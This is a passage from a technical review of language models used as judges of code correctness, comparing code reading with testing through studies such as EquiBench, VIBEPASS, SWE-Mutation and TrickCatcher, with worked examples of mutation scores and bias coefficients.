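Crupi and colleagues also concluded that judges systematically underestimate human-written code. They suggest that such code looks less natural to a language model than code from another model. If so, human authorship would itself make code unconventional to a judge. Farrag's paper repeats the finding without testing it, so Crupi and colleagues' method is worth checking.

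Their measure is a bias coefficient. For $n$ functions from the same source, let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge accepts function $i$ and 0 if not, and let $O_i$ be 1 if the function passes its tests and 0 if not. The coefficient is

$$b = \frac{\sum J_i - \sum O_i}{n}.$$

A positive value means the judge accepts more functions than pass, and a negative value means it accepts fewer. The five better judges averaged −0.45 on human-written Java functions. The study seems to have mislabeled its two rows of averages; if the labels are correct, the figure is −0.37. The averages were positive for code from all eight models.

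Every human-written function in the study passes its tests, because these functions are the benchmark's own solutions and the researchers removed any that failed. So $O_i$ is always 1 for human-written code, and the coefficient can't be above zero however lenient the judge is.

To see how much this matters, let $p$ be the share of functions from a source that pass, $\alpha$ the judge's false acceptance rate and $\beta$ its false rejection rate. The judge accepts a share $p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$ of the functions. Subtracting the share that pass gives

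$$b = (1-p)\,\alpha - p\,\beta.$$

For human-written code, $p = 1$, so the formula reduces to $b = -\beta$, the negative of the false rejection rate.

If GPT-4 treated all authors alike, with its overall Java rates of $\alpha = 0.50$ and $\beta = 0.28$, its coefficient for human-written code would be −0.28. If only 30% of a model's functions passed, the coefficient for that model would be $0.7 \times 0.50 - 0.3 \times 0.28$, or about +0.27. This positive value would come entirely from the failing functions, even though it would look like a strong preference for the model's code.

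There may still be a real difference between how GPT-4 judges human-written and model-written code. Its actual coefficient for human-written Java functions was −0.47, so it accepted 53% of them, compared with 72% of all passing Java functions. It must therefore have accepted more than 72% of the passing functions that models wrote.

However, the human-written functions cover all 184 Java problems, including the hard ones, while a model's passing functions cover only the problems it could solve. Correct solutions to easy problems are probably easier to recognize. Human-written functions may also rely more on other code from the same project, which the judge couldn't see.

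A fair comparison would use only problems for which a person and a model have both written a passing function, and compare how often judges wrongly reject the human and model functions. It would also need failing functions written by people, to check whether judges are stricter with human code in general or only worse at recognizing when it is correct.

### Different algorithms and optimized code

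For code that differs more deeply, the closest evidence comes from equivalence checking, where a model sees two programs and decides whether they always give the same output. This resembles judging a program against a trusted solution, so calling two equivalent programs different is roughly like a false rejection.

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Some are in CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors, where an automatic tool had reorganized one program to run faster. Others are in x86-64 assembly, a processor's low-level instructions. In one assembly pair, the first program counts the 1s in a binary number with a loop, and the second does it with a single instruction, `popcnt`. A search program had found the shorter version and proved that the two are equivalent.

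The table shows how often four models called a pair different.

| Model | Equivalent CUDA pairs | Other CUDA pairs | Equivalent assembly pairs | Other assembly pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 72.5% | 90.5% | 30.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 42.5% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 97.5% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 56.0% | 94.5% |

On CUDA, o1-mini and DeepSeek V3 called nearly every pair different, and even the best models recognized little more than a quarter of the equivalent pairs. Length may explain part of this, since the CUDA programs average 437 lines. But the assembly programs average only 14 lines, and the models still called 30% to 56% of the equivalent pairs different, so length can't explain those results.

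The high scores on the other CUDA pairs don't show that the models catch subtle bugs. Li and colleagues took the code in each pair from different programs, so a model could succeed by noticing that the two look unrelated. In a harder test, they started with an optimized program that o3-mini had correctly matched with its original. They made two broken versions of it, each missing one of the two instructions that make parallel threads wait for each other. The model called both equivalent to the original, even though it was too strict with optimized code in general.

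EquiBench also includes pairs of Python answers to contest problems. Averaged over 17 models, accuracy was 76.4% when one program was a copy of the other or a wrong answer, with its variables renamed, and 67.3% when the two came from separate submissions that could use different algorithms. Accuracy was almost the same, 67.0%, when separate submissions also had their variables renamed. The algorithm seems to matter more than the names here, but these figures combine equivalent programs judged different with different programs judged equivalent.

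Sun, Gheyi and colleagues (2026) report the two kinds separately in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*. They paired contest solutions that people wrote independently, using 500 problems for each comparison.

| Model | Language | Two correct solutions called different | One correct and one incorrect called different |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | C++ | 17% | 83% |
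| o4-mini | Java | 16% | 89% |
| o4-mini | Python | 20% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | C++ | 41% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Java | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Python | 34% | 93% |

These models were better at recognizing that two programs behave differently than at recognizing that two different-looking programs behave the same, except for o4-mini on C++, where the two error rates were equal. Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini relied partly on how similar the programs looked and that its answers varied substantially between identical runs. A second reading of the originals would have measured this kind of instability in Crupi and colleagues' experiment.

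Two independent solutions may both be conventional, though, because most people who solve a contest problem probably use one of a few standard methods. Judges might make many more errors on a rare method, and an average over randomly chosen pairs would hardly show it.

A judge can also go wrong by treating a reference solution as the only acceptable one. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) has a grading scheme designed to prevent this for written descriptions of algorithms. The judge first decides whether the algorithm would solve every valid input within the limits on time and memory. It then records whether the method matches the official one or is a valid alternative.

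### Current models on unfamiliar code

Newer models do much better on restructured programs, according to *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* by Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026). The researchers invented two small programming languages so that models couldn't rely on familiar conventions. Both languages use strange symbols for ordinary operations, and one also reverses the conditions of loops and conditionals. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each judged 100 pairs of programs in each language. The models recognized the two programs as equivalent in 906 of 1,000 cases.

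This is encouraging, but every pair in the test is equivalent, so the models may simply have become more willing to say yes.

The explanations suggest that a correct acceptance doesn't always rest on a sound argument. One example is a program for drawing the Mandelbrot set, a well-known fractal, next to an optimized version. The optimized program saves the squares of $x$ and $y$ for reuse and gets $2xy$ from them with the identity

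$$2xy = (x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2.$$

The optimized version also resets its variables at the start of each pixel, whereas the original resets them at the end of the previous one. Sol and Opus each answered three times, and all six answers correctly called the programs equivalent. But in one answer, Opus claimed that $x$ and $y$ match in the two programs at the start of every pass through the outer loop. Wang and colleagues traced a run in which they don't. At the start of the second pixel, the original had $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, while the optimized version still had $x = 5$ and $y = 0$ because it hadn't reset them yet.

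When the models had to write a proof that software could check, only 56.4% of their first attempts passed. Some attempts failed only because they were badly formatted, so the models didn't necessarily misunderstand 43.6% of the programs. With feedback from the checker, about 80% passed, and Opus's pass rate rose from 54.5% to 97.5%.

Studies of tasks other than judging whether code is correct give mixed results. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict a program's output and found that most still performed well when the program was rewritten without changing its meaning, though a few leading models were exceptions. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found that coding agents are sensitive to the structure of the surrounding code.

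### Is unfamiliarity the reason?

One possible explanation is that a judge compares the code with the solution it would have written. It would then accept familiar code too easily and object to anything else. Jin and Chen cite evidence that language models used as judges can favor outputs resembling their own.

The evidence that language-model judges prefer their own code is weak. In Crupi and colleagues' study, GPT-4 had a bias coefficient of 0.41 for its own Java code and 0.19 to 0.35 for code from the other models, a difference the researchers considered negligible. But the coefficient falls as more of a model's functions pass, and GPT-4 probably wrote more passing functions than the smaller models did. That would lower the coefficient for its own code, so its preference could be larger than these figures suggest.

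A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge someone else's solution to it. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model that wrote a correct program for a problem and then accepted a wrong one for the same problem.

Moon and colleagues' results count against a simple version of the explanation that judges reject correct code because it is unfamiliar. Variable names made of 24 random letters are about as unfamiliar as names can be, but they mostly made judges more lenient. The invented languages are also unfamiliar, yet current models still recognized most of the equivalent pairs.

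Difficulty may matter more than unfamiliarity. A heavily optimized CUDA program is unusual, but it is also long and hard to follow, so a judge may lose track of it and mark it as wrong. Wang and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects by using matching programs in both of their languages. With the conditions reversed, the models' scores for applying the language's individual rules fell by 19 points, and the share of accepted proofs fell by less than nine. Breaking a familiar convention therefore seems to cause mistakes even when the program is no more complicated.

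If familiarity does help, the low false rejection rates that Farrag measured may understate how often judges reject correct code that is new to them. A judge may recognize some of the public canonical programs, and it couldn't do that with an original solution to a new problem.

Some objections in Farrag's data also seem to concern how the code is written rather than what it does. Six judges rejected supposedly correct Python programs 195 times and proposed a fix each time. In 39 of those cases, the fixed program gave the same output as the original on every model-generated test input. A few of these comparisons used malformed or empty inputs. Farrag also didn't check whether the rejected programs were unusual, so the judges could just as easily have imagined bugs in ordinary code.

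A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. For each specification, researchers could collect several correct programs, from the standard solution to very rare ones, and insert a similar bug into a copy of each. The judge would read every version several times. This would show how often it rejects correct code and accepts buggy code for each kind of program, and how often its verdict on the same code changes.

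## Does reading code find bugs that tests miss?

Reading code catches some bugs that tests miss, especially when the tests are weak. How often is mostly unknown, because the usual benchmarks rely on tests to label programs as correct or buggy. Models are also better at declaring a program buggy than at finding an input on which it fails.

### What a test needs to expose a bug

Lecture notes from George Mason University list four conditions for a test to reveal a bug. The test must run the faulty code, the code must produce a wrong value, that value must affect the output, and the test must check a part of the output that is wrong. A test can miss the bug by failing to meet any of these conditions.

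```python
def amount_due(total, years):
    """Return what a customer owes. Members pay 2 less for each
    year of membership, but nobody pays less than 0."""
    if years > 0:
        total = total - (2 * years)
    return max(total, 0)
```

Suppose a bug turns `2 * years` into `2 + years`. Only the last of these five tests exposes it.

| Input | The test requires | Correct program | Buggy program | Why the test passes or fails |
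|---|---|---|---|---|
| total 20, years 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | The faulty line never runs |
| total 20, years 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | The line runs, but 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2 |
| total 3, years 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | `total` becomes −4 instead of −7, and `max` turns both into 0 |
| total 20, years 5 | a result of at least 0 | 10 | 13 | The output is wrong, but the check is too loose |
| total 20, years 5 | 10 | 10 | 13 | The test fails and exposes the bug |

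*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) treats a passing test as a strong case of coincidence if the fault disturbed the program's state, as it does here for the customer who owes 3. Such passes may be common. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) cites Lin and colleagues, who concluded that tests miss mutants mainly because the disturbance never reaches the output.

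A judge that reads the function doesn't need an input that exposes the bug. It can see that the plus sign doesn't match "for each year". But it may miss the mismatch, whereas the last test fails every time.

### Mutation score

The mutation score measures how well a test suite catches inserted bugs. If a tool makes $m$ mutants, $e$ of them are equivalent to the original, and $k$ make at least one test fail, then

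$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{k}{m - e}.$$

Here are three mutants of `amount_due` and three of the tests from above. Each cell gives the mutant's output.

| Mutant | total 20, years 2, requires 16 | total 3, years 5, requires 0 | total 20, years 5, requires 10 | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2 * years` becomes `2 + years` | 16, passes | 0, passes | 13, fails | Yes |
| `max(total, 0)` becomes `max(total, 1)` | 16, passes | 1, fails | 10, passes | Yes |
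| `years > 0` becomes `years > 1` | 16, passes | 0, passes | 10, passes | No |

None of the three mutants is equivalent, so the score is 2/3, or 67%. A test for a customer in their first year (total 20, years 1, expected result 18) would catch the remaining mutant and raise the score to 100%. Changing `years > 0` to `years >= 0` would produce an equivalent mutant, because subtracting 0 changes nothing, and the formula excludes equivalent mutants.

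The test with two years of membership runs every line of the function but catches none of the mutants. Line coverage, the share of lines that a test suite runs, is therefore a poor guide to how many bugs the suite will catch. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found the same with real bugs: detection rates differed greatly even though coverage was almost the same. Tests written by people covered 84.8% of the lines and caught 5 of 29 historical Python bugs, while tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 88.5% and caught 20. The model had a large advantage, because its prompt included a description of each bug and the eventual fix.

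### When tests supply the labels

A mutation score is a detection rate, so one could compare it directly with a judge's detection rate on the same mutants. Most benchmarks don't allow this because they count a program as correct if it passes the tests and buggy if it fails, which gives the tests a detection rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 0% by construction. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), for example, scores a judge that only reads code against the test results, so the judge can at best match the tests.

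As Farrag found, a judge can also lose points for rejecting a wrong program that passes the tests. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi and colleagues tried to limit this by looking for very weak tests before they tried their judges. They found 17 problems whose tests a dummy function could pass.

Real test suites have the same weakness. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two studies of changes that AI systems proposed for SWE-bench. In one, a manual check of 251 changes proposed by a GPT-4 agent found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. In the other, which covered three systems, an average of 7.8% of the passing changes were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) attributes such cases to tests that never run the changed code and tests that run it without checking enough. These correspond to the first and fourth rows of the `amount_due` table.

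If a study includes only programs that pass the visible tests, the comparison favors code reading, because those tests then catch nothing. A fair comparison would include all the buggy programs and identify them by a method that neither side has used, such as hidden tests or careful human inspection. Dong's data come close to this. The visible tests caught 60 of 170 buggy programs, and repeated readings by a judge caught 33 of the remaining 110 but also rejected some correct programs.

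QuixBugs gives a more extreme example. Its released tests caught only 5 of the 40 buggy programs, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught 38 by reading the code, though it also rejected many correct programs. Stronger tests caught all 40.

People who read code also find bugs that tests miss. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports that code by GPT-4o passed 124 of 143 test suites from open-source projects. The researchers then compared the models' changes with the human versions and traced them by hand, using inputs that triggered the original bugs. Some of the models' changes did nothing. The researchers concluded that failures to fix a bug can go unnoticed because no test covers it.

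### VIBEPASS: finding the input that fails

A judge that has found a bug should be able to give an input that exposes it. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 173 wrong solutions written by models for 76 contest problems, nearly all of medium or hard difficulty. Each solution passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests, with a median of 71%. The study left out programs that crashed or ran out of time, so every bug produces a wrong answer. The most common bugs were missing edge cases (32%), incorrect conditions (28%) and off-by-one errors (27%).

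Twelve models did two versions of the task. In one, the prompt told the model that the program had a bug and asked for a test, meaning an input and its correct output. In the other, the model first had to decide whether the program was correct, and it wrote a test only if it rejected the program. A test counted if the input was valid for the problem, the buggy program gave the wrong output for it, and the model's stated output matched that of an accepted human solution.

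The table shows average outcomes as percentages of the 173 programs, derived from the averages that Bansal and colleagues report for each step.

| Outcome | Model had to judge first | Model knew of a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the buggy program | 28.6% | |
| Chose an input that the problem doesn't allow | 3.1% | 13.6% |
| Chose an allowed input that doesn't reveal the bug | 12.4% | 22.6% |
| Chose a revealing input but gave the wrong output | 6.0% | 2.5% |
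| Wrote a test that exposes the bug | 49.9% | 61.3% |

The models rejected 71.4% of the programs, which VIBEPASS calls judgment accuracy. All twelve models' scores correspond to whole numbers out of 173, which shows that the figure covers only buggy programs. It is therefore a detection rate, and VIBEPASS does not give a false rejection rate.

Requiring the model to supply a test partly makes up for this, since it can't expose a bug just by rejecting the program. In 15.5% of cases, the model rejected the program but gave no input that revealed the bug. Some of those rejections were probably for faults that didn't exist, and in others the model may have understood the bug but chosen an input that didn't trigger it.

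When the models knew about the bug, their most common failure was to choose an allowed input on which the buggy program works. Choosing an allowed input is fairly easy because the problem statement gives the limits. To reveal the bug, an input must meet the first three conditions for exposing a fault, so the model needs some idea of where the program goes wrong. For example, two years of membership is a sensible input for testing the faulty `amount_due`, but it doesn't reveal the bug. Once a model had a revealing input, it gave the right output 96% of the time.

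The same difficulty in finding a failing case probably explains many of the wrong acceptances. Bansal and colleagues compared each model's results in the two versions. Once the models knew that a bug existed, they found a failing case for 71.2% of the programs they had rejected but only 33.6% of those they had accepted.

The ability to expose bugs doesn't closely follow the ability to write correct programs, as these five models show.

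| Model | Problems solved from scratch | Buggy programs rejected | Rejected with a test that exposes the bug | Exposed when told of a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 82.7% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 71.1% | 85.0% | 63.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 80.4% | 48.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 39.9% | 15.6% | 26.0% |

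Of the twelve models, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most problems, but it supported fewer than half of its possible rejections with a working test. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment once, and stronger models have come out since.

VIBEPASS can't show whether reading code finds bugs that the official tests miss, because the labels came from those tests. The pass rates do give a rough estimate of how often a single test exposes a bug. The average program fails 39% of its official tests, so one random test would expose the bug less often than a test written by a model that has been told about it. But running more tests takes little compute. For a program that passes 71% of the tests, the chance that ten random ones all miss the bug is about $0.71^{10}$, or 3%.

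A poor test can also make repairs less likely to succeed. Models repaired the programs successfully in 47.6% of cases without a test, 45.9% with a test from the earlier task, and 41.6% after writing a new test themselves. Where both tests were sound, repairs succeeded about as often with the models' own tests (64.2%) as without a test (63.9%).

### Model-written tests in whole codebases

*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many inserted bugs model-written tests catch in real codebases, rather than in contest problems, which have precise statements and simple inputs. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 inserted realistic mistakes into the correct solutions to 800 tasks, 500 in Python and 300 in nine other languages. Each of the 2,636 resulting buggy versions, called mutants, fails at least one official test. The researchers also had a model write ten test suites for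 each task and kept the mutants that passed these suites most often.

Seven models then wrote tests from scratch for the Python tasks. These are the results with Claude Code, a program that lets a model read, edit and run code.

| Model | Mutants caught | Suites that fail on the original bug and pass on the correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 40.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.1% | 19.2% |
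| GLM-4.6 | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.1% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 38.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 33.2% | 26.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.7% | 19.2% |

The detection rates are hard to interpret without the last column. A suite counts as catching a mutant even if it also fails on the correct program, so a suite that always failed would catch every mutant. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a suite that distinguished the original bug from its fix in only 40% of tasks.

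With a simpler agent program, the models caught 39.8% of these mutants on average, compared with 71.0% of mutants made by mechanical rules. Part of that gap exists because Sun and colleagues had kept the mutants that model-written tests tended to miss. The models did better when they could extend an existing test suite. Claude Sonnet 4.5, again with Claude Code, caught 81.2% of the mutants that the existing tests had missed.

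Tests written by newer models catch more bugs, but they also reject a lot of correct code. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran model-written tests against 82,579 proposed changes for 619 tasks, with an average of about 45 correct and 89 wrong changes per task.

| Model | Wrong changes rejected | Correct changes accepted | Tasks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
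| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

A task counted as having no errors only if its tests reproduced the original bug, accepted every correct change and rejected every wrong one. That is a strict standard with more than a hundred changes per task, but accepting only half of the correct changes is a poor result even by a looser one.

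One task concerns a setting in the web server Caddy that controls which network addresses it uses by default. GPT-5.6 Sol's test required an error if the setting was empty. Neither the bug report nor the official tests require this, and the test rejected a correct change because of it. Judges that read code invent requirements in much the same way. The test also ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted a change that the official tests reject. It is debatable whether this was a mistake, because the bug report doesn't mention the order and Lu and colleagues took their labels from the official tests.

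Model-written tests can also repeat the mistake in the code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a Java function that should compare two pieces of text but returns false if Java stores them as different types. A model given the buggy function treated this behavior as intended and wrote a test that required it. The judge that accepted "Bob" as the winner of the coin game made the same kind of error.

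*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that expected outputs are a problem even with good inputs. Given fault-triggering inputs and a written specification, model-written suites detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code. In VIBEPASS, however, the models nearly always predicted the correct output once they had the right input. VIBEPASS's precise problem statements may have helped, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

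### TrickCatcher: bugs that survive existing tests

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, looked for bugs that existing tests miss. In one example, a program receives three whole numbers from 1 to 10 and should answer yes if they are 5, 5 and 7 in any order. The buggy program only checks whether they add up to 17. It passes all four existing tests but wrongly answers yes to 5, 4 and 8.

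Only 72 of the 1,000 possible inputs expose this bug. A hundred random inputs would almost certainly include at least one of them, but someone would still have to know that the answer should be no. Liu and colleagues' method, TrickCatcher, gets the inputs by running code and the answers from a model that has read the program:

1. A model reads the specification and the program, looks for bugs, and writes up to ten repaired versions. TrickCatcher discards any version that fails the existing tests.
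2. The model writes a short program that generates allowed inputs.
3. TrickCatcher runs the original and the repaired versions on each input. If any version disagrees with the original, TrickCatcher takes the most common differing answer as correct.

The last step deliberately avoids a majority vote, which would pick the buggy answer if seven of ten versions still added up the numbers and three checked them properly. A repaired version can be useful even if it has a bug of its own, as long as it gives the right output for the input that exposes the original bug.

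The table shows results with GPT-3.5 and ten repaired versions, on 151 AI-written Python programs and 251 human-written C++ programs. All of these programs have bugs but pass their existing tests.

| Method | Python bugs exposed | Python alarms that were right | C++ bugs exposed | C++ alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a test | 1.2% | 8.3% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Ask the model for a repair | 41.4% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 34.6% |
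| TrickCatcher | 37.1% | 83.1% | 29.4% | 69.6% |

On the Python programs, reading the code and proposing a repair found slightly more bugs than TrickCatcher, but half of the repairs were wrong. An alarm from the repair method counted as right if the repaired program was correct. Running the code made the alarms much more reliable. On the C++ programs, TrickCatcher exposed more bugs than the repair method. With DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, TrickCatcher exposed 44.0% of the Python bugs, and 90.4% of its alarms were right.

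TrickCatcher raised few false alarms on correct programs. It produced about five across the canonical Python programs when it used ten repaired versions, and 2.6 when it used two. But it missed more than half of the bugs in every test.

### Cost and coverage

Reading code avoids the work of setting up tests, and it can also be faster than running them. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that models trained to score a program in a single pass were 8.6 times as fast as full test suites. A judge that reasons at length or searches a codebase will lose some or all of that speed advantage. Once a test suite exists, rerunning it also takes little work.

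*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that methods that don't run code can be less reliable and may respond to style instead of behavior. But in *R2E-Gym* (2025), on most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests helped distinguish good changes from bad ones. On a small share of problems, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong changes and failed correct ones.

Reading can reveal a fault on an input that nobody thought to test, such as a first-year member in `amount_due`. A judge can also review code that nobody can run, and notice when the tests check too little. Running code shows what happens when a program calls other software, including effects that depend on the installed version or the operating system. A judge often has to guess at these. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Claude Opus 4.5 made some of its errors by assuming what a function did without tracing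 it fully. A test that called the function would have shown its behavior.

Meta uses both testing and code reading. According to *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026), a model writes new tests for each risky change before release. A test may fail because of a bug or because the engineer meant to change the behavior, so language models and fixed rules first assess which failures look like real bugs. This reduced what people had to review by 70%, and the tests have stopped severe bugs from reaching users.

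## Does a judge do better when code is run?

Running code helps a judge when the run tests the point in dispute. If a judge wrongly rejects a program because it expects a certain input to fail, running the program on that input can overturn the rejection. Correcting a false acceptance requires running the program on an input that triggers the bug. Several methods researchers have tried mostly run something else, such as easy examples or the judge's own rewrite of the program, and have helped much less.

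### Showing the judge test results

The simplest method is to run the program first and put the results in the prompt. Farrag did this with the examples printed in each specification. The judges got the usual request for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, plus a list showing each example call's returned value, its expected value and whether the two matched.

On the audited labels, this lowered the false rejection rate by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7). Judges changed 96 rejections of supposedly correct programs to acceptances, and 57 acceptances to rejections. Some of these changes would have happened anyway. In a separate check, judges took a second look at programs they had wrongly rejected, with no new evidence, and reversed 28 of 167 rejections.

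Most of the improvement came from programs that turned out to be defective. Judges made 39 fewer rejections on net, but only about eight fewer without the 79 defective programs. That is a drop of 0.4 points in the false rejection rate, which could be chance. The defective programs usually pass their printed examples and fail elsewhere, so the passing results may have reassured judges who had been right to object.

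Passing an example is weak evidence if most buggy programs pass it too. Suppose every sound program passes the examples and a share $q$ of buggy programs also pass. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{buggy} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{1}{q} \times \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{buggy})}.$$

If 10% of programs are buggy, a pass raises the chance that a program is sound from 90% to only 90.9% when $q$ is 0.9, compared with 98.9% when $q$ is 0.1. Subtle bugs have a high $q$. A failed example is much stronger evidence, whatever $q$ is. This fits the findings for the inserted bugs, where the results turned 22 acceptances into rejections and only 5 rejections into acceptances.

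Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 2.4 percentage points more of the correct programs when it saw the results. However, some of its answers came through different software, and the increase could be due to chance on the pairs without that problem.

Test results help judges far more when they settle whether the code is correct. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* gave six judges 122 attempts by a coding agent to fix issues in Python projects, of which 90 were wrong and 32 correct. The judges could accept, reject or answer "uncertain". In one condition they saw organized but unchecked notes on the changed code, the requirements and what might be missing. In the other they saw the official test results.

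| Judge | Wrong changes rejected, notes | Correct changes rejected, notes | Wrong changes rejected, official results | Correct changes rejected, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

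With only the notes, the judges could barely tell wrong changes from correct ones. The notes could make a correct change look suspicious. For example, the notes on one correct change to a PHP tool included a warning that the change had modified a test file. With the official results, five of the six judges improved on both measures.

The researchers say this improvement is an upper limit. The judges saw results from the same official tests that supplied the labels, and the prompt told them to follow those results. A judge could therefore get a perfect score just by repeating them.

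Even so, some judges got it wrong. In another set, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 10 of 61 correct changes after misreading the evidence. In one answer, it claimed that the relevant tests had failed but cited a line showing that they had passed. The researchers recommend letting software act on a decisive test result without asking a small model to interpret it.

### Letting the judge run code

A judge that can run code can choose its own inputs, so it could test a suspected bug before rejecting a program. The GPT-6.2 Astra agent that Farrag tested rarely did this. It caught every buggy HumanEval program but also rejected 18.2% of the correct ones.

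According to the session logs, the agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of these, it replaced the program with its own fixed version and ran only that. In two others, every attempt to run a program failed, and in the remaining one it ran the program it had been given. All 171 reviews ended in rejection, so the agent ran nothing in the 117 reviews where it accepted the program. It seems to have used Python mainly to check its own fix after deciding that the program needed one.

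Running the repair doesn't show whether the original was broken. Take the correct palindrome function from earlier, and suppose a judge objects that it compares only half of the string:

```python
def is_palindrome(s):
    return all(s[i] == s[-1 - i] for i in range(len(s) // 2))

def rewrite(s):
    return s == s[::-1]
```

If the judge runs `rewrite("abca")`, it gets False, the right answer, and may think this confirms that it fixed a bug. But `is_palindrome("abca")` also returns False, and the judge would have to run that call to learn that its objection was mistaken. The useful test is to run the submitted program on an input where the judge expects it to fail, which is the kind of input VIBEPASS asked models to find.

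The agent's 18.2% rejection rate doesn't show whether being allowed to run code made it better or worse. Without tools, GPT-6 Luna, a chat model from the same company, rejected 16.8% of the same supposedly correct programs, but it is a different model. Farrag doesn't report the agent's rate with the defective programs removed, so some of its 26 rejections may have been justified.

### Testing the proposed fix

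Jin and Chen designed a filter that runs both programs. It acts only when a judge has rejected a program and proposed a fix, so it can reverse a false rejection but can't catch a bug that the judge missed. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes extra tests, using only inputs that the specification allows.
2. The filter runs the submitted program and the proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and the extra ones.
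3. It compares the results and either reverses the rejection or keeps it.

| Submitted program | Proposed fix | Likely reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | The fix introduced a bug | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | The judge found a real bug | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | The fix is inadequate, or an extra test demands too much | Rely on the benchmark's tests and ask the judge again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, reject |

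In the palindrome example, both versions pass and give the same outputs, so the filter would accept the original. But the filter will overturn a correct rejection if the tests miss a program's bug and the judge's fix leaves that bug in place or breaks something else.

The filter greatly reduced false rejections by the five older judges. These are averages under the longest prompt:

| Benchmark | Correct programs rejected, before | Correct programs rejected, after | Buggy programs accepted, before | Buggy programs accepted, after |
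|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

These results depend on tests that a reviewer would rarely have. The filter used the benchmark's own tests, which nearly all the canonical programs pass. Running those tests without the judge would have rejected even fewer canonical programs. MBPP is a partial exception because its released assertions never ran, so the filter relied on the extra tests and on whether each program would load.

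### The filter with newer judges

Farrag reran the filter on the six newer judges' verdicts, using several sets of tests. Every row of this table except the first shows the rates after filtering.

| Tests available to the filter | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Released tests, MBPP assertions never called | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| The same tests, with the assertions called | 8.6% | 1.2% |
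| Only the specification's own examples | 8.6% | 1.2% |

When the assertions ran, the filter reversed 62 of 195 rejections of correct Python programs, or 31.8%. These were the 39 cases mentioned earlier, in which the two programs' outputs always matched, and 23 in which the fix failed where the original didn't. The filter also reversed 11 correct rejections of programs with inserted bugs, compared with 19 when the MBPP assertions never ran.

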